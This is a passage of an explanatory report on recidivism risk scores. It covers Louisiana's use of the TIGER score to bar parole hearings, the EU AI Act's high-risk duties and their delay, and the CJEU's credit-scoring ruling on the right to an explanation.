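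If Alexander could add up his own score, he would learn why it was moderate and that nothing he did in prison could lower it. Louisiana's parole rules, as published by Justia, refer to both static factors and dynamic ones, which can change, so it seems that a prisoner could lower his score. But the dynamic factors may serve mainly to identify which programmes he needs.

His strongest objection is therefore to how the state uses the score. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said its purpose was to direct counselling and training to the people most likely to return to prison. Even if a rating is accurate for a group, a strict bar keeps many people in prison who would not reoffend. If 40% of people with a moderate rating would reoffend, the bar also applies to the other 60%, and none of them can argue that they are the exception.

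Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record, could make that argument in 2021. A board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong, the prison warden described how hard he had worked, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Under the present law, the board could not have heard his case. Nearly four years after his release, he was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole, though one success does not show that the tool is inaccurate.

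Legal scholars raised two further objections with ProPublica. Megan Stevenson, who also studied Virginia's sentencing scores, said that counting past employment makes poor people less eligible for parole than rich people. Sonja Starr said the law may violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing a punishment, because many prisoners received their sentences when parole was still available.

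The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, defended it as a way to stop unrealistic applications from delaying deserving ones. Yet the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

The board freed 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, down from 858 in the two years before, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. TIGER is only part of the reason. The new law also requires a unanimous vote and three years without a major disciplinary offence, and Landry has appointed five of the seven board members. The board's director also says that earlier reforms had already released many of the prisoners with less complicated cases. TIGER's clearest direct effect is that at least 70 hearings were cancelled because of risk scores in the rule's first four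 and a half months.

The rule was still in use in January 2026. In May, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) wrote in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the board had largely ceded its power to an algorithm. The rule will affect fewer people over time, because the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024) abolishes parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed since 1 August 2024. The score therefore mainly affects people in prison for earlier crimes.

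Guidance from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, would have applied to this change of purpose. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces three hypothetical cases that the Council's AI task force released in September 2026, including one about classifying prisoners. The task force starts from the idea that the same technology raises different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and on whom. By that standard, Louisiana should have reassessed TIGER, a guide to services, before using it to bar prisoners from parole. But the case studies are advice for agencies, and a prisoner cannot enforce them.

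### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some crime prediction and regulates the rest. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

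The word "solely" leaves room for most of the tools discussed here, which use criminal records and advise a human decision-maker. Singh and Castillo note that the Act treats recidivism risk assessment as a high-risk use of AI. This brings several duties:

- Developers must show that the system is suitably accurate and robust, and must deal with feedback loops, such as when biased arrests lead to biased predictions.
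- They must make it transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output, and supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limits.
- The agency must assign people to oversee the system who understand those limits, watch for automation bias and can override the output.

Most of these duties help the agency, rather than the prisoner, understand the tool. A separate article gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. National or EU law can make exceptions.

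The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, which include law enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so the deadline for an older tool such as RisCanvi may be later than 2027.

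The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and the right is in a different chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed. A prisoner who asked for an explanation now would probably hear that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

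The Act may not cover the simplest tools, because it defines an AI system as machine-based. A clerk who adds up a score by hand from a printed table is probably not using an AI system. The prisoner would then have no right to an explanation under the Act, though they would need one less because the score comes from a printed table.

### What an explanation must contain

The EU's highest court has ruled on a similar right in data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as poor. In case C-203/22, the court decided that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

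According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it used but does not have to disclose the algorithm. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

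The European court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* discusses how EU law conflicted with an Austrian rule that generally denied access if it would endanger a business secret. The Wisconsin court upheld the use of COMPAS without knowing how the formula worked, whereas the European ruling would at least require someone independent of the company to examine it.

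The ruling does not directly protect most people with a recidivism score, because the EU has a separate data protection law for police and prisons. That law gives people access to their data but does not expressly give them a right to know the logic behind an automated decision. A prisoner refused parole therefore seems to have a less clear right to an explanation than a customer refused a phone contract.

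None of these rules requires an interpretable model. Wisconsin requires warnings and independent reasons, Canada requires evidence that a tool is accurate, and Idaho requires disclosure. The AI Act's right to an explanation comes closest to requiring a statement of reasons. The ruling in C-203/22 is stricter because the explanation must describe what the company actually did, clearly enough for someone to challenge it.

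An agency that uses a black-box model will struggle to meet that standard, because post-hoc explanations can conflict and a counterfactual leaves out most of how the tool works. An agency that uses a points table can disclose the formula and explain the score on the same page. The law therefore gives agencies a practical reason to choose an interpretable model, but doesn't require one.

It also gives a man with a high risk score no clear way to challenge the choice of that model over an equally accurate one that would have rated him low risk. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy would help him, but none of these rules requires it.
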